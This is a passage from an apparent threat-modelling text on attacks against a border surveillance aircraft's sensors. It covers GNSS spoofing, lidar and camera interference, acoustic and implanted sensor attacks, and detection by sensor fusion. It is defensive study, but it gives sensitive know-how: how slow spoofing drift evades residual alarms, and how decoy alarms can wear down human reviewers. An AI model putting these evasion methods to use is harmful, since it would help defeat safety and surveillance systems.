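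Jamming a surveillance aircraft's satellite navigation is cheaper than spoofing it, but spoofing is more useful to a smuggler. If the signal is jammed, the aircraft still sends its operator a picture of the smuggler's truck, but without a reliable map position. Spoofing makes the aircraft report the truck on the wrong road, and a patrol drives there. Encrypted military signals are much harder to counterfeit, but they can still be jammed, and an attacker can sometimes record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. The threat model should therefore state which signals the receiver uses.

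### Laser spoofing of lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. The example aircraft doesn't carry it, but many ground vehicles do, and the best recent experiments on moving targets involve lidar.

If a lidar pulse returns after time t, the object is at a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A truck 60 metres away returns a pulse after 400 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver after 200 nanoseconds, the lidar may record an object at 30 metres. The attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing at each instant to put a false object in a chosen place. Newer models vary their timing at random, which makes this much harder, although manufacturers added the feature to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Hiding a real object takes less precision. A rapid stream of false pulses replaces the real reflections with scattered points, and the detector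 no longer recognises the object.

Before 2025, researchers had demonstrated lidar spoofing only from 15 metres or less, against targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that finds a lidar by the infrared light it emits, tracks it with a motor and fires an array of lasers at it. In testing, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road at up to 60 km/h, towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and the device began its attack from about 110 metres away.

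Sato and colleagues tested two lidars this way. One, the Hesai AT128, varies the gap between successive pulses and accepts only reflections with the right gap. A fast enough stream of false pulses will sometimes match the gap by chance, but firing that fast overheats the attacker's laser. The team got around this by firing at full speed only while the lidar was scanning the pedestrian.

The success rates need to be compared with how often the detectors missed the pedestrian without an attack. The table below gives miss rates calculated from the published detection rates. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

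| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The Horizon results are convincing at every distance shown. The AT128 results are convincing beyond 50 metres, but at 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, so the 50% "success rate" at that range is not evidence that the attack had any effect. The paper attributes the lower success rate at this range mainly to the attack device's receiver, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light, so the device didn't fire.

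Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden, and in a separate test it stopped for a wall that wasn't there. These tests took place at 5 and 15 km/h because of safety concerns and limited space. The study therefore demonstrated attacks at high speed and attacks on a self-driving vehicle, but not the two together.

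The road was also flat and straight, and with the lidar's height known in advance, the device aimed only left and right. It couldn't follow an aircraft, which climbs, banks and passes overhead. A well-funded attacker could probably add vertical tracking, which is an ordinary engineering problem.

To cause harm, a false reading also has to get past the rest of the vehicle's software. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how a hidden object can lead to a collision. The attack has to persist from scan to scan, the object has to be close, and the vehicle has to rely on lidar more than on its other sensors.

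Lidar spoofing can also corrupt a robot's estimate of its own position. Many robots work out how far they have moved by comparing successive lidar scans, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a roadside attack on this method. It assumes that the robot follows a known route and uses only lidar to find its position, which excludes most vehicles with satellite navigation or inertial sensors. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the attack work in cities and indoors by changing the false lidar points over time. Earlier attacks often failed in these places because real walls and corners outweighed the false points. Their proposed defence uses the inertial sensors that most such machines already carry.

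Blocking stray laser light wouldn't stop every attack on a lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used electromagnetic interference to disturb the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the beam-steering parts. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the points produced when false pulses flood a scan as nearly random noise, so it recovers the scene from the full light signal at the receiver instead.

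Feng and colleagues point out that a chance reflection can cause the same lidar failure as an attacker's laser pulse. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that every lidar failure is an attack.

### Light and radio interference in cameras

Each photodiode in a camera can hold only so much charge. A bright enough beam fills the photodiodes, so they can't register any more light and the picture goes white. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues report that such attacks have worked from beyond 10 metres with hand-held equipment costing less than $100, but add that keeping a laser on a distant sensor usually requires a fixed mount.

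Suppose the aircraft flies 500 metres above the road. A laser beam that widens by one millimetre per metre would be half a metre across when it reached the aircraft, and the smuggler would have to keep that spot on the lens as the aircraft moved. A tracking mount could perhaps do this. The picture would go blank for some seconds, which would hide the truck, but the operator would then know that somebody on that stretch of road has a laser.

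Radio interference could in principle alter images more subtly, depending on the type of image sensor. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that researchers have inserted chosen patterns into pictures from CCD sensors, an older type, with control over individual pixels. On CMOS sensors, which most cameras now use, the usual result is purple stripes. These may stop a detector from recognising a truck, but the attacker can't simply remove the truck from the picture and leave the road unchanged.

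Distance rules out most of these attacks from the ground. Zhang and colleagues tested four CMOS sensors in a laboratory, usually with 3 watts of power and the antenna 5 centimetres away. At 20 centimetres the stripes disappeared. If the signal weakened only with the square of the distance, matching its strength at 20 centimetres from 500 metres away would take (500 / 0.2)² × 3 watts, or about 19 megawatts. An antenna that concentrated the power a hundredfold would still need 190 kilowatts. This estimate is crude, since cameras and cables differ and signals fall off even faster very close to an antenna, but the power required is far more than a smuggler's roadside equipment could supply.

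The material between the antenna and the target also affects the range of an attack. In *Ghost Talk*, a 2013 study, interference affected implantable heart devices from one to two metres away in open air. When the researchers put the devices in salt water to imitate the human body, the distance fell to about 5 centimetres. A metal aircraft body could also weaken a signal, while a plastic one would have little effect.

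Much of the research on how these stripes affect AI models doesn't use a transmitter. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan et al., 2025) simulates the interference on pictures of traffic because real attack data are hard to obtain. Such work can show how much a given stripe degrades a detector's performance, but not whether anyone could produce that stripe from across a street.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to detect the interference. Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to measure its own background noise. Radio interference can change the values of these "optically black" pixels but the scene can't, so a program raises an alarm when the values vary too much.

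An attacker altering many rows of an image must stay below the alarm threshold in every one. If the chance of staying below it is 0.9 for each row, and rows are independent, the chance of staying below it in all of 100 rows is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

With the threshold set to make missed attacks and false alarms equally common, the error rate was between 0.9% and 4.2%, depending on the sensor. Over 10,000 pictures per patrol, that means 90 to 420 false alarms, so the service would have to raise the threshold or wait for several suspicious pictures in a row. It would also need the camera maker's help, because most commercial sensors don't give users access to the covered pixels. Zhang and colleagues had to imitate them by covering ordinary pixels. The check would probably miss a laser pointed at the lens, since the cover keeps light off the pixels being checked.

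### Radar

Radar also measures distance by timing reflections, using radio waves. An attacker can jam it with noise, or record its signal and send back a copy. A copy that arrives 100 nanoseconds later than the true reflection makes the object seem 15 metres farther away. To make something appear closer than the attacker's transmitter, the attacker must predict the radar's signal and send the copy before that signal arrives.

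Most radars also measure speed, using the small change in frequency that a moving object causes. To fake an approaching vehicle convincingly, an attacker must vary the delay of the false signal and shift its frequency to match. Otherwise the radar will show an object that gets closer while its measured speed is zero. Aiming is easier than with lidar because radio beams are much wider than laser beams.

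Yan and colleagues' review lists successful jamming and spoofing of vehicle radar. That work dates from 2020 or earlier, so it shows the attacks are possible but is a poor guide to current radars. The border aircraft has no radar. If the service adds one, it should ask the manufacturer for tests against delayed copies of the radar's signal as well as noise.

### Sound against motion sensors

The gyroscopes and accelerometers in a small aircraft contain microscopic masses on springs. Each mass has a resonant frequency, at which even weak pushes make it swing widely. Sound at that frequency shakes the mass, and the sensor reports a rotation or acceleration that isn't happening. Yan and colleagues describe work in which random gyroscope readings could prevent a drone from flying properly. They also cite a case in which sound was used to control a device. The device was a toy car steered by tilting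 a phone, and the sound steered it while the phone lay still.

The border fleet also uses its inertial readings to place trucks on the map. If the aircraft is at height h and its tilt reading is wrong by an angle θ, a truck directly below appears h × tan θ from its true position. At 500 metres, an error of 2 degrees shifts the truck's apparent position by about 17 metres, which could matter where two tracks run side by side. An error of 30 degrees would shift it by 289 metres, but an error that large would more likely bring the aircraft down.

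In the studies that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues reviewed, nobody carried out an acoustic attack on a sensor from farther than 7.7 metres. The attacks also needed an amplifier too bulky to carry and prior knowledge of the sensor's resonant frequency. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so reaching an aircraft at 500 metres would take about 4,200 times as much power as at 7.7 metres, before counting what the air absorbs. The attack is more plausible against an aircraft on the ground, where it might spoil the sensor's calibration before take-off.

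Xiao, Zhu and colleagues suggest another way to overcome the distance: making a part already on board, such as a motor, produce the sound. They offer this as an idea for research and report no test. An attacker who could control the motors that precisely would usually have simpler ways to crash the aircraft.

### SenTrojan: implants that wait for a signal

All the attacks described so far exploit weaknesses that the sensor's designers left by accident. In *SenTrojan*, Wang and colleagues altered the analogue circuits of commercial sensors in two ways to study what an attacker could do by adding a weakness deliberately.

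The first type adds a small circuit that activates when it detects an unusual signal, such as a certain strength of light or a burst of ultrasound. If the circuit monitors the sensor's own signal, the trigger must last a few seconds, so that a typical factory test is too short to activate it. Other versions monitor an added light sensor or microphone and need no delay, because factory tests rarely expose a temperature sensor, for example, to laser light. Once activated, the circuit replaces the reading with a preset value or cuts off the sensor. It can lock in that state, so the false reading continues after the attacker's signal stops, until someone resets the sensor.

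In the second type, the attacker changes one ordinary component, without adding a separate trigger circuit, so that the sensor distorts a particular outside signal in the same way as the amplifier that averaged −1 volt. For example, changing a resistor in the power supply of an inclination sensor slightly lowers the amplifier's upper limit. Normal readings never reach the limit, but sound at the resonant frequency drives the signal into it, producing a false tilt reading that lasts only as long as the sound.

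| Sensor | Type of implant | Outside signal | What the attacker adds | Successful activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (3 cases) | Trigger circuit | Laser | 3 small chips, 8 simple parts | 82–100% |
| Temperature (2) | Trigger circuit | Laser | The same, plus a light sensor | 96–100% |
| Microphone (2) | Trigger circuit | Ultrasound | 3 small chips, 12 simple parts | 96–98% |
| Infrared and pressure (3) | Trigger circuit | Ultrasound | The same, plus a microphone | 94–96% |
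| Microphone (1) | Altered component | Ultrasound | 1 part | 100% |
| Inclination (2) | Altered component | Sound | 1 part | 98–100% |
| Temperature (1) | Altered component | Radio | A different length of wire | 96% |

The fourteen cases cover thirteen sensor models, because one microphone appears with both types of implant. None was a camera, lidar, radar or satellite receiver, so the two inclination sensors are the closest match to the border aircraft's equipment. One sensor's tilt readings were wrong by up to 159 degrees, while those of the other, a similar part from the same manufacturer, were wrong by up to 26 degrees. Unaltered sensors showed no error when exposed to the same sound.

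Wang and colleagues fed the first sensor's readings into a flight simulator, where a 30-degree error made the aircraft roll to the right and lose height, but they did not fly a real aircraft. The trigger distances were also short. They tested light sensors from 1 metre and microphones from 20 centimetres. The implant increased the distance from which the attack could silence one microphone from 0.5 to 5.1 metres. A roadside smuggler using sound would still be far out of range of an aircraft. A laser would carry farther, but the aircraft's inertial sensor would then need an extra part that responds to light.

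The parts would cost an attacker very little, and the hard part is getting them into the right sensor. One complete implant for a microphone took up about 6 by 2 millimetres of a circuit board. An attacker could insert an implant during design, manufacture, assembly or repair.

The implants are hard to find because the altered sensors behaved almost normally. Drift, background noise and response time changed by less than 5%. Power use changed more, by up to 16.5% in the inclination sensors. Wang and colleagues consider this inconspicuous because a sensor's power use varies with what it is measuring. But a laboratory with a sensor it knows to be clean can compare the two under the same steady input, and the difference in power use might well expose the implant. An impedance test, which measures how the circuit resists a changing current, may reveal the added trigger circuits, but a single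 altered component would be hard to detect this way.

Testers can also expose the sensor to sound, light and radio signals outside its normal range and watch for odd readings. This is more likely to work on the second type, which responds at once, than on circuits that respond only after a long signal or a sequence of signals.

The study reports no accidental activations, but this is weak evidence that the implant would stay inactive on an aircraft. The team ran the light sensors for 72 hours but recorded each inclination sensor for only seven and a half minutes, in 45 ten-second recordings across nine fixed angles. A flying aircraft shakes constantly, and if its motors excited the resonant frequency, the implant could activate and be discovered on the first flight. An attacker would have to know the aircraft well enough to avoid this.

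SenTrojan belongs to both embedded manipulation and sensor-level corruption because the attack needs two separate acts, and preventing either one stops it. Somebody alters the sensor before or between flights, and somebody sends the sound signal afterwards, perhaps years later and in another country. Listing the attack only as embedded manipulation would leave out the second person, who has to get close to the aircraft. If it were listed only as sensor corruption, an assessor would test one healthy sensor, find that sound doesn't affect it, and wrongly clear the whole fleet.

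### False readings and misleading scenes

Yan and colleagues exclude attacks in which the sensor's reading is accurate, such as holding a hairdryer to a thermometer. The air at the thermometer really is hot, so a better thermometer would give the same reading. For the same reason, they exclude fake fingers on fingerprint readers and the flares that draw heat-seeking missiles away from aircraft.

The printed sheet on a truck's roof is one such case. Shielding the cable or checking the black pixels doesn't help, because no false signal enters the camera. The people who train and test the detector can add pictures of disguised trucks, or the system can use a second kind of sensor, such as a heat sensor, which the printed pattern may not affect. Better training does little, however, for an aircraft whose camera sends a blank white picture.

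A lidar calculates an object's position as if its pulse travelled in a straight line. If a mirror redirects the pulse, the lidar measures the travel time correctly but puts the object in the wrong place. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used flat mirrors to add objects to a lidar's view or remove them, and studied the effects on driving in a simulator. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used a mirror that a motor swings from side to side. In a real-world test, it shifted a lidar's estimate of its own position by up to 6.03 metres. The lidar was a recent model with protection against spoofing, but this didn't help because the returning light was the lidar's own.

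The mirror produces a false reading, but a threat model should classify it by its remedy, because that determines who has to act. Checking the pulses can't help, so the software has to recognise reflections or consult another sensor. The mirror therefore belongs with the misleading scenes.

### The sensor entries for the aircraft

The table fills in the form for the aircraft's own sensors, assuming an altitude of 500 metres. The budgets are again invented. None of these attacks requires knowledge of the detector, so the table leaves out that field.

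| Attack | Location | Access | Time of insertion | Goal | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam satellite navigation | Receiver | A1; one transmitter, a day's preparation | In service | Remove map positions along one stretch of road | Until the jamming stops and the receiver finds the satellites again |
| Spoof satellite navigation | Receiver | A1; a transmitter that imitates satellites, a receiver to practise on, a way to track the aircraft | In service | Place a truck on the wrong road | Until the false signals stop and the receiver recovers |
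| Dazzle the camera | Image sensor | A1; a laser on a tracking mount, weeks of practice | In service, as the aircraft passes | Hide everything for a few seconds | Ends with the light, unless it damages the sensor |
| Radio interference with the camera | Camera cable | A3; one repair visit, a small transmitter hidden beside the cable | During maintenance | Spoil the pictures on a chosen flight | Until maintainers find the transmitter |
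| Sound against motion sensors | Gyroscopes and accelerometers | Within a few metres of a parked aircraft; an amplifier and a sensor to practise on | Before take-off | Spoil the calibration | Ends with the sound, or at the next calibration |
| Implant in an inclination sensor | Sensor's analogue circuit | Supply chain or repair depot; later, a second person within a few metres | At manufacture or repair, then again in service | Report a false tilt | The alteration stays until someone replaces the sensor; the false tilt ends with the sound |

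In the threat model, the entry for disturbing the camera now names someone at the repair depot as the attacker. The draft named a smuggler using commercial radio equipment from the roadside, but the distances achieved in laboratory tests don't support that. The smuggler's most realistic options are the two attacks on satellite navigation. The spoofing entry can't be final until the service confirms whether the receiver uses encrypted signals.

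The implant's entry describes the published version, which works only while the sound continues. A version that locks itself on would be worse, because someone at the airfield could activate it just before take-off. Wang and colleagues built locking implants for other sensors but not for an inclination sensor, and the entry should include this.

The printed sheet gets an entry of its own, with the team that trains the detector as its owner.

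## Checking sensors against each other

A roadside transmitter that deceives an aircraft's satellite receiver does not affect the aircraft's accelerometers or gyroscopes. If the receiver reports a sudden 50-metre move sideways but the motion sensors register none, one of them must be wrong. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that GPS spoofing interfered with US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border.

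### Comparing a satellite position with a predicted one

Navigation systems usually combine the two kinds of sensor with a Kalman filter. This program repeatedly predicts the next position from its last estimate and the motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with the satellite position. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain each position is.

Take one dimension, and suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 8 m and the satellite position 6 m. If their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 m. The filter multiplies each difference by a gain

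K = 8² / (8² + 6²) = 0.64

and adds the result to the prediction. A satellite position 5 m east of the prediction therefore moves the estimate 3.2 m east.

Engineers call the difference the residual, or innovation, and use it to test the satellite position. Without an attack, the residual exceeds three standard deviations (30 m here) about 0.27% of the time. A spoofer who suddenly shifts the position by 50 m produces a residual of about five standard deviations, so the filter can discard the reading and raise an alarm.

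For several dimensions, a chi-squared test combines the squared residuals, scaled by their expected size. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.841 as the usual threshold. In one dimension, this corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations and rejects 5% of genuine readings, which is acceptable if the filter only skips them but far too many if each one interrupts an operator.

### How a slow drift passes the test

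A false position could also start at the true one and move away by 2 m per update. The filter shifts its estimate by 64% of each residual, so its next prediction already contains most of the error. Without random noise, a residual of d metres is followed by one of 0.36d + 2, and the residuals settle at 2 / 0.64, or about 3.1 m.

| Update | Offset of the false position | Residual | Error in the estimate |
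|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | 2.0 m | 1.3 m |
| 2 | 4 m | 2.7 m | 3.0 m |
| 3 | 6 m | 3.0 m | 4.9 m |
| 10 | 20 m | 3.1 m | 18.9 m |
| 100 | 200 m | 3.1 m | 198.9 m |

After 100 updates the estimate is almost 200 m wrong, but the residual is still only about a tenth of the alarm threshold. With random noise included, the drift raises the chance of an alarm at any one update only from 0.27% to about 0.4%.

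The filter's accuracy estimate gives no warning either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Impact Assessment of GNSS Spoofing Attacks on INS/GNSS Integrated Navigation System*, simulated a flight in which the false position drifted by 0.3 metres per second for 300 seconds. The error grew to 90 metres, but the filter's error bound stayed the same. It stayed the same even when a faster drift produced an error of about two nautical miles, because the filter calculates the bound from the noise its designers expected and hardly uses the readings. Liu and colleagues warn that two common integrity monitors in civil aviation rely on this bound.

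Better motion sensors make a drift easier to catch. If the prediction's standard deviation were 2 m, the gain would fall to 0.1 and the same drift would push the residual towards 20 m. The residual would cross the new alarm threshold of 19 m after 29 updates, when the estimate would be about 41 m wrong.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Response Characteristics of Key Filtering Parameters and Applicability of Interference Detection*, found a similar effect when they added simulated spoofing to recordings from a real vehicle. A smooth drift of several hundred metres in a minute produced horizontal residuals that peaked at 18 to 33 times their normal standard deviation with good motion sensors, but only 4 to 9 times with poor ones. They conclude that cheap sensors carry an extremely high risk of missed detection. That seems too strong for this drift, since a peak of four standard deviations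 would still trigger an alarm set at three. But a drift a tenth as large would add less than one standard deviation and could easily go unnoticed.

### What exposes a slow drift

A test can detect a steady drift by averaging many residuals, because random errors tend to cancel out and the drift does not. The average of N normal residuals has a standard deviation of 10/√N metres, so an average of 3.1 m reaches three standard deviations after about 93 updates. By then the estimate is 185 m wrong. A slower drift causes a larger error before the test detects it. At 0.5 m per update, the residual settles at 0.78 m, and the test needs about 1,475 updates, during which the position moves 737 m.

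Real filters are harder to monitor than the one in this example because they also estimate the errors of their motion sensors. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the filter adjusted these estimates to fit the drift, and the average residual returned to nearly zero. A long window therefore has to include the start of the attack to detect it.

The adjustment can itself reveal the attack. Under a drift of 1 metre per second, the filter attributed an error of more than 0.3 degrees per hour to a gyroscope specified at 0.01 degrees per hour. Liu and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the estimated error reaches three to five times the manufacturer's figure, or higher, and acknowledge that a deteriorating sensor could also trigger it. The simulated aircraft had aviation-grade sensors. Small unmanned aircraft use cheaper gyroscopes, whose normal errors are much larger and could hide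 the change.

More precise satellite measurements can speed up detection. Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022), in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, tracked the phase of the satellites' radio waves, which reveals movements of less than a centimetre. When a car hits a bump, its antenna rises a few centimetres and its motion sensors register the jolt, but a spoofer can't predict the bump well enough to imitate it. The team added worst-case attacks to recordings from Austin, Texas, and detected them within two seconds. An earlier test based on positions took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second. Gusts of wind could serve the same purpose as bumps for an aircraft, but the method also needs a reference receiver on the ground.

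A skilled attacker may avoid a steady drift. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) ran repeated simulated flights to find false satellite positions that would do the most harm and raise the fewest alarms. The simulated drone used a learned program to steer around moving obstacles. The best attacks cut its mission success from about 98% to 28–29%. Four residual tests, including one that accumulates small deviations over time, scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. To mount such an attack, the attacker has to rehearse against the drone's navigation software. The border aircraft flies over open country, so the collision rates don't transfer to it, but the poor detection scores are a reason not to rely on longer windows alone.

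An independent position reference avoids much of this difficulty. The aircraft could match its camera's view of the ground to stored terrain images. Even if the resulting positions had a standard deviation of 15 m, comparing them with the filter's estimate would expose the example drift after about 25 updates. The method needs recognisable ground, so it may fail over sand, cloud or a dark landscape.

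*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Coupled Visual/Inertial/GNSS Navigation System* uses the camera and motion sensors to estimate how far the vehicle has moved. *Probabilistic detection of GNSS spoofing using opportunistic information* (2023) estimates position from the signal strength of mobile phone masts, which may be scarce along a remote border.

A reference that drifts sets its own limit on detection. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) derive the slowest attack that a simple comparison with such a reference can catch:

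v = 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)

Here γ is the fastest drift of the reference, tₛ is the time the attack starts and T is the length of the flight. If the reference can drift by 3 centimetres per second and the attack starts a quarter of the way into a one-hour flight, v is 8 centimetres per second. An attacker who stays just below that speed could move the position by about 216 m. Noise in the reference makes the limit slightly worse.

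The direction of the radio signals can also reveal spoofing, because satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. *Performance Analysis of GNSS/INS Loosely Coupled Integration Systems under Spoofing Attacks* notes that receivers with several antennas can monitor the direction of arrival. For groups of drones, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes using parallax, the way a nearby transmitter's direction and distance differ from one drone to the next.

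Authentication adds a digital signature to the satellite's message, so an attacker cannot forge a valid message. The attacker can still rebroadcast genuine signals, as with encrypted military ones. A receiver that accepts the copies calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. *MIXED-SENSE* (2024) cites successful attacks of this kind on Galileo's authenticated service, and demonstrates the attack with a rogue drone that flies close to its victim and keeps the residuals below the alarm threshold. The detector recognises the attack using position data from a separate network of four cameras. The border fleet could use cameras in this way near its airfield, but probably not along the whole road.

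### When fusion stops an attack and when it helps one

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one result. Shen and colleagues tested the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which combines satellite navigation, lidar and motion sensors. They searched for the largest error that satellite spoofing could cause at different moments in a recorded drive. In 71% of cases, even the best attack moved the estimated position by less than 50 cm. Driving the car off the road would have required an error of more than 90 cm, so fusion usually stopped the attack.

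In a few cases, however, when sensor noise or other difficulties had made the filter's position estimate less certain, the error grew exponentially past two metres. The aircraft example shows why greater uncertainty helps an attacker. If the prediction's standard deviation rises from 8 m to 18 m, the alarm threshold rises from 30 m to 57 m and the gain from 0.64 to 0.9. The 50 m jump now passes the test and moves the estimate by 45 m. If an accurate lidar position arrives next, it differs from the estimate by 45 m, and the filter rejects the correct reading as an outlier.

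Shen and colleagues built an attack that spoofs gently until it detects a vulnerable period, then increases the error rapidly. On six recorded drives, given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, it forced the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane in 91.3%. A real attacker would not know the best settings. When the team estimated them beforehand, which took up to half a day, average success fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The attacker also has to follow the car and track its position precisely, which is harder with an aircraft.

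The residual test works for objects as well as positions. Suppose a lidar measures the distance to a car with a standard deviation of 0.3 m and a radar with 0.4 m. The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so a disagreement of more than 1.5 m, or three standard deviations, should raise an alarm. If an attacker shifts the lidar reading slowly and the software updates a shared estimate each time, the same drift problem occurs.

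Missed detections are harder to interpret. A radar may get only a weak reflection from a pedestrian, and a camera may record little at night, so when one sensor misses an object that another reports, this is only weak evidence that the other is under attack. The designer has to choose how many sensors must agree before the system reports an object.

| Rule for camera, lidar and radar | Sensors an attacker must corrupt to hide an object | To invent one |
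|---|---|---|
| Report it if any sensor detects it | 3 | 1 |
| Report it if two detect it | 2 | 2 |
| Report it only if all three detect it | 1 | 3 |

The table applies when all three sensors would normally detect a real object. The first rule suits a surveillance system where the main concern is missing vehicles, provided that someone can review the extra false reports.

Many modern detectors apply no such rule. A neural network merges the camera and lidar data internally and produces one set of bounding boxes, so there is no separate lidar result to check against the camera's. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes an attack on these models through the camera alone. Lidar contributes more to their accuracy, but an assessor should still test the combined detector with each sensor corrupted in turn, including the camera.

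### When a majority vote works

If three independent sensors are each wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong together only about 0.03% of the time. If a shared cause also makes all three wrong 0.2% of the time, a majority vote fails almost eight times as often. Against an attacker, these probabilities matter less than the number of separate attacks needed to corrupt a majority.

Three identical satellite receivers on one aircraft may all accept the same false signals and agree on the wrong position. Sensors of different types can also share a weakness, and a backup cannot reliably check a sensor it depends on. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes how GPS spoofing corrupted an aircraft's inertial reference system because that system took periodic updates from GPS.

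Sensors can also share suppliers and software. A hidden circuit in a converter chip could corrupt three sensors if all of them contain that chip. If three sensors send their data through one driver program, an attacker who controls the program can rewrite all three readings. Before relying on a vote, the armed service should trace each sensor's power, clock, software, chips and reference data back to their sources.

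Comparing aircraft with one another has a similar flaw. Two aircraft can measure the distance between them by radio and check it against their satellite positions. But if a spoofer shifts both positions 100 m east, the distance between those positions doesn't change. In simulations by Park and Yoo, one such cooperative test flagged a shared drift only 1.7% of the time, less than its 5% false alarm rate.

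The autopilot's built-in check also raised no alarm, but a separate program that analysed the sequence of residuals afterwards detected all 20 attacks at each speed tested, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second. It raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack, but ten flights are too few to establish its false alarm rate.

Park and Yoo recovered the drones' true positions by giving some of the drones an independent reference. Adding references helped only when the references' errors were independent of each other. With a 10% rate of shared failures, detection fell from 100% to 17%.

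The example aircraft currently cannot use majority voting to check its position. Its motion sensors only measure changes from a starting point, so a disagreement with the satellite receiver reveals a problem but not which source is wrong. Terrain matching would provide the third estimate needed for a vote.

### Sensors that check their own echoes

Lidar and radar can vary the signal they send and accept only echoes that match it, as the Hesai AT128 does with the gap between its pulses. If a lidar chooses that gap at random from 16 values, an attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing it once and a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing it four times in a row.

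An attacker who floods the sensor with pulses doesn't need to guess, as the roadside attack on the AT128 showed. The lidar can detect a flood by occasionally skipping a pulse, because any pulse that arrives during the silence must come from another source. If the lidar skips 1% of its pulses at random, a flood lasting 100 pulses goes undetected 37% of the time, but one lasting 500 pulses goes undetected only 0.7% of the time. The lidar loses 1% of its measurements as a result.

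An attacker can instead wait for each pulse and copy it. The copy passes both checks, but as with radar, the false object can only appear farther away than the attacker's device. False readings caused by a mirror also pass. A reading that passes both checks can therefore still be false, and another vehicle's lidar can cause a check to fail when there is no attack.

Cameras and satellite receivers send out no signal, but they can change how they receive one. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* compares signal strengths as the antenna tilts. Genuine satellites lie in different directions, so their signals change by different amounts, whereas signals from a single spoofer change similarly. An aircraft could make this check during an ordinary turn. A camera could occasionally take a picture with no exposure, which, like the covered pixels, could reveal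 electrical interference but not a laser.

### False alarms, accidental and deliberate

At one update per second, a three-hour patrol has 10,800 updates, and an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off about 29 times without any attack. An alarm set at five would go off by chance on about one patrol in 160, but it would catch a 50 m jump only half the time. It is better to wait for three alarms in a row at three standard deviations. Independent errors would almost never cause this, but a sudden jump would, because the filter rejects each false position and the residual stays near 50 m.

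Errors aren't always independent. Satellite signals that bounce off buildings can disturb many readings in a row, and Clements and colleagues warn that a threshold high enough to ignore these reflections may miss dangerous spoofing. They therefore measured normal behaviour in the streets where they tested their method. The border service could do the same by recording residuals on ordinary patrols in each area.

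Some alarms correctly detect false signals that nobody meant as an attack. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 conference in Portland where someone did not properly switch off a satellite signal simulator. Phones within about 10 metres locked onto its signal and reported the wrong date or time.

An attacker may also want the alarm to go off. If the aircraft returns to base whenever its sensors disagree, a smuggler can use a crude transmitter to send it away from the road. If the alarm only alerts the operator, the smuggler can trigger it every night until the operator stops paying attention. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a similar use of decoys, in which a flood of false detections occupies the human reviewers until they have to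 ignore the AI system. The report, which otherwise recommends sensor fusion, does not test this tactic.

The response to an alarm therefore needs as much care as the threshold. The aircraft can stop using satellite positions, navigate by its motion sensors and keep sending pictures marked with an uncertain location. Liu and colleagues recommend restarting the position calculation from stored readings that predate the attack, because spoofing will already have corrupted the filter's corrections to the motion sensors. In their simulation, going back 50 seconds reduced the later position error from about 150 m to 90 m. The position estimate of a small aircraft with cheaper sensors would drift faster, and the aircraft might soon have to leave the area.

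Repeated alarms over one stretch of road are also a reason to send a patrol there. The threat model should list deliberate false alarms as a separate attack, carried out by a smuggler at A1 using a simple transmitter. The smuggler wants to send the aircraft home or make its operator ignore the alarm.

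## Ranking the threats by feasibility and consequence

The threat model for the border fleet lists more attacks than the armed service can afford to prevent. Some require only a roadside transmitter, while others require people at a foundry and a repair depot to work together. An assessor can begin the ranking with what attackers have already done outside laboratories.

### What attackers have done in the field

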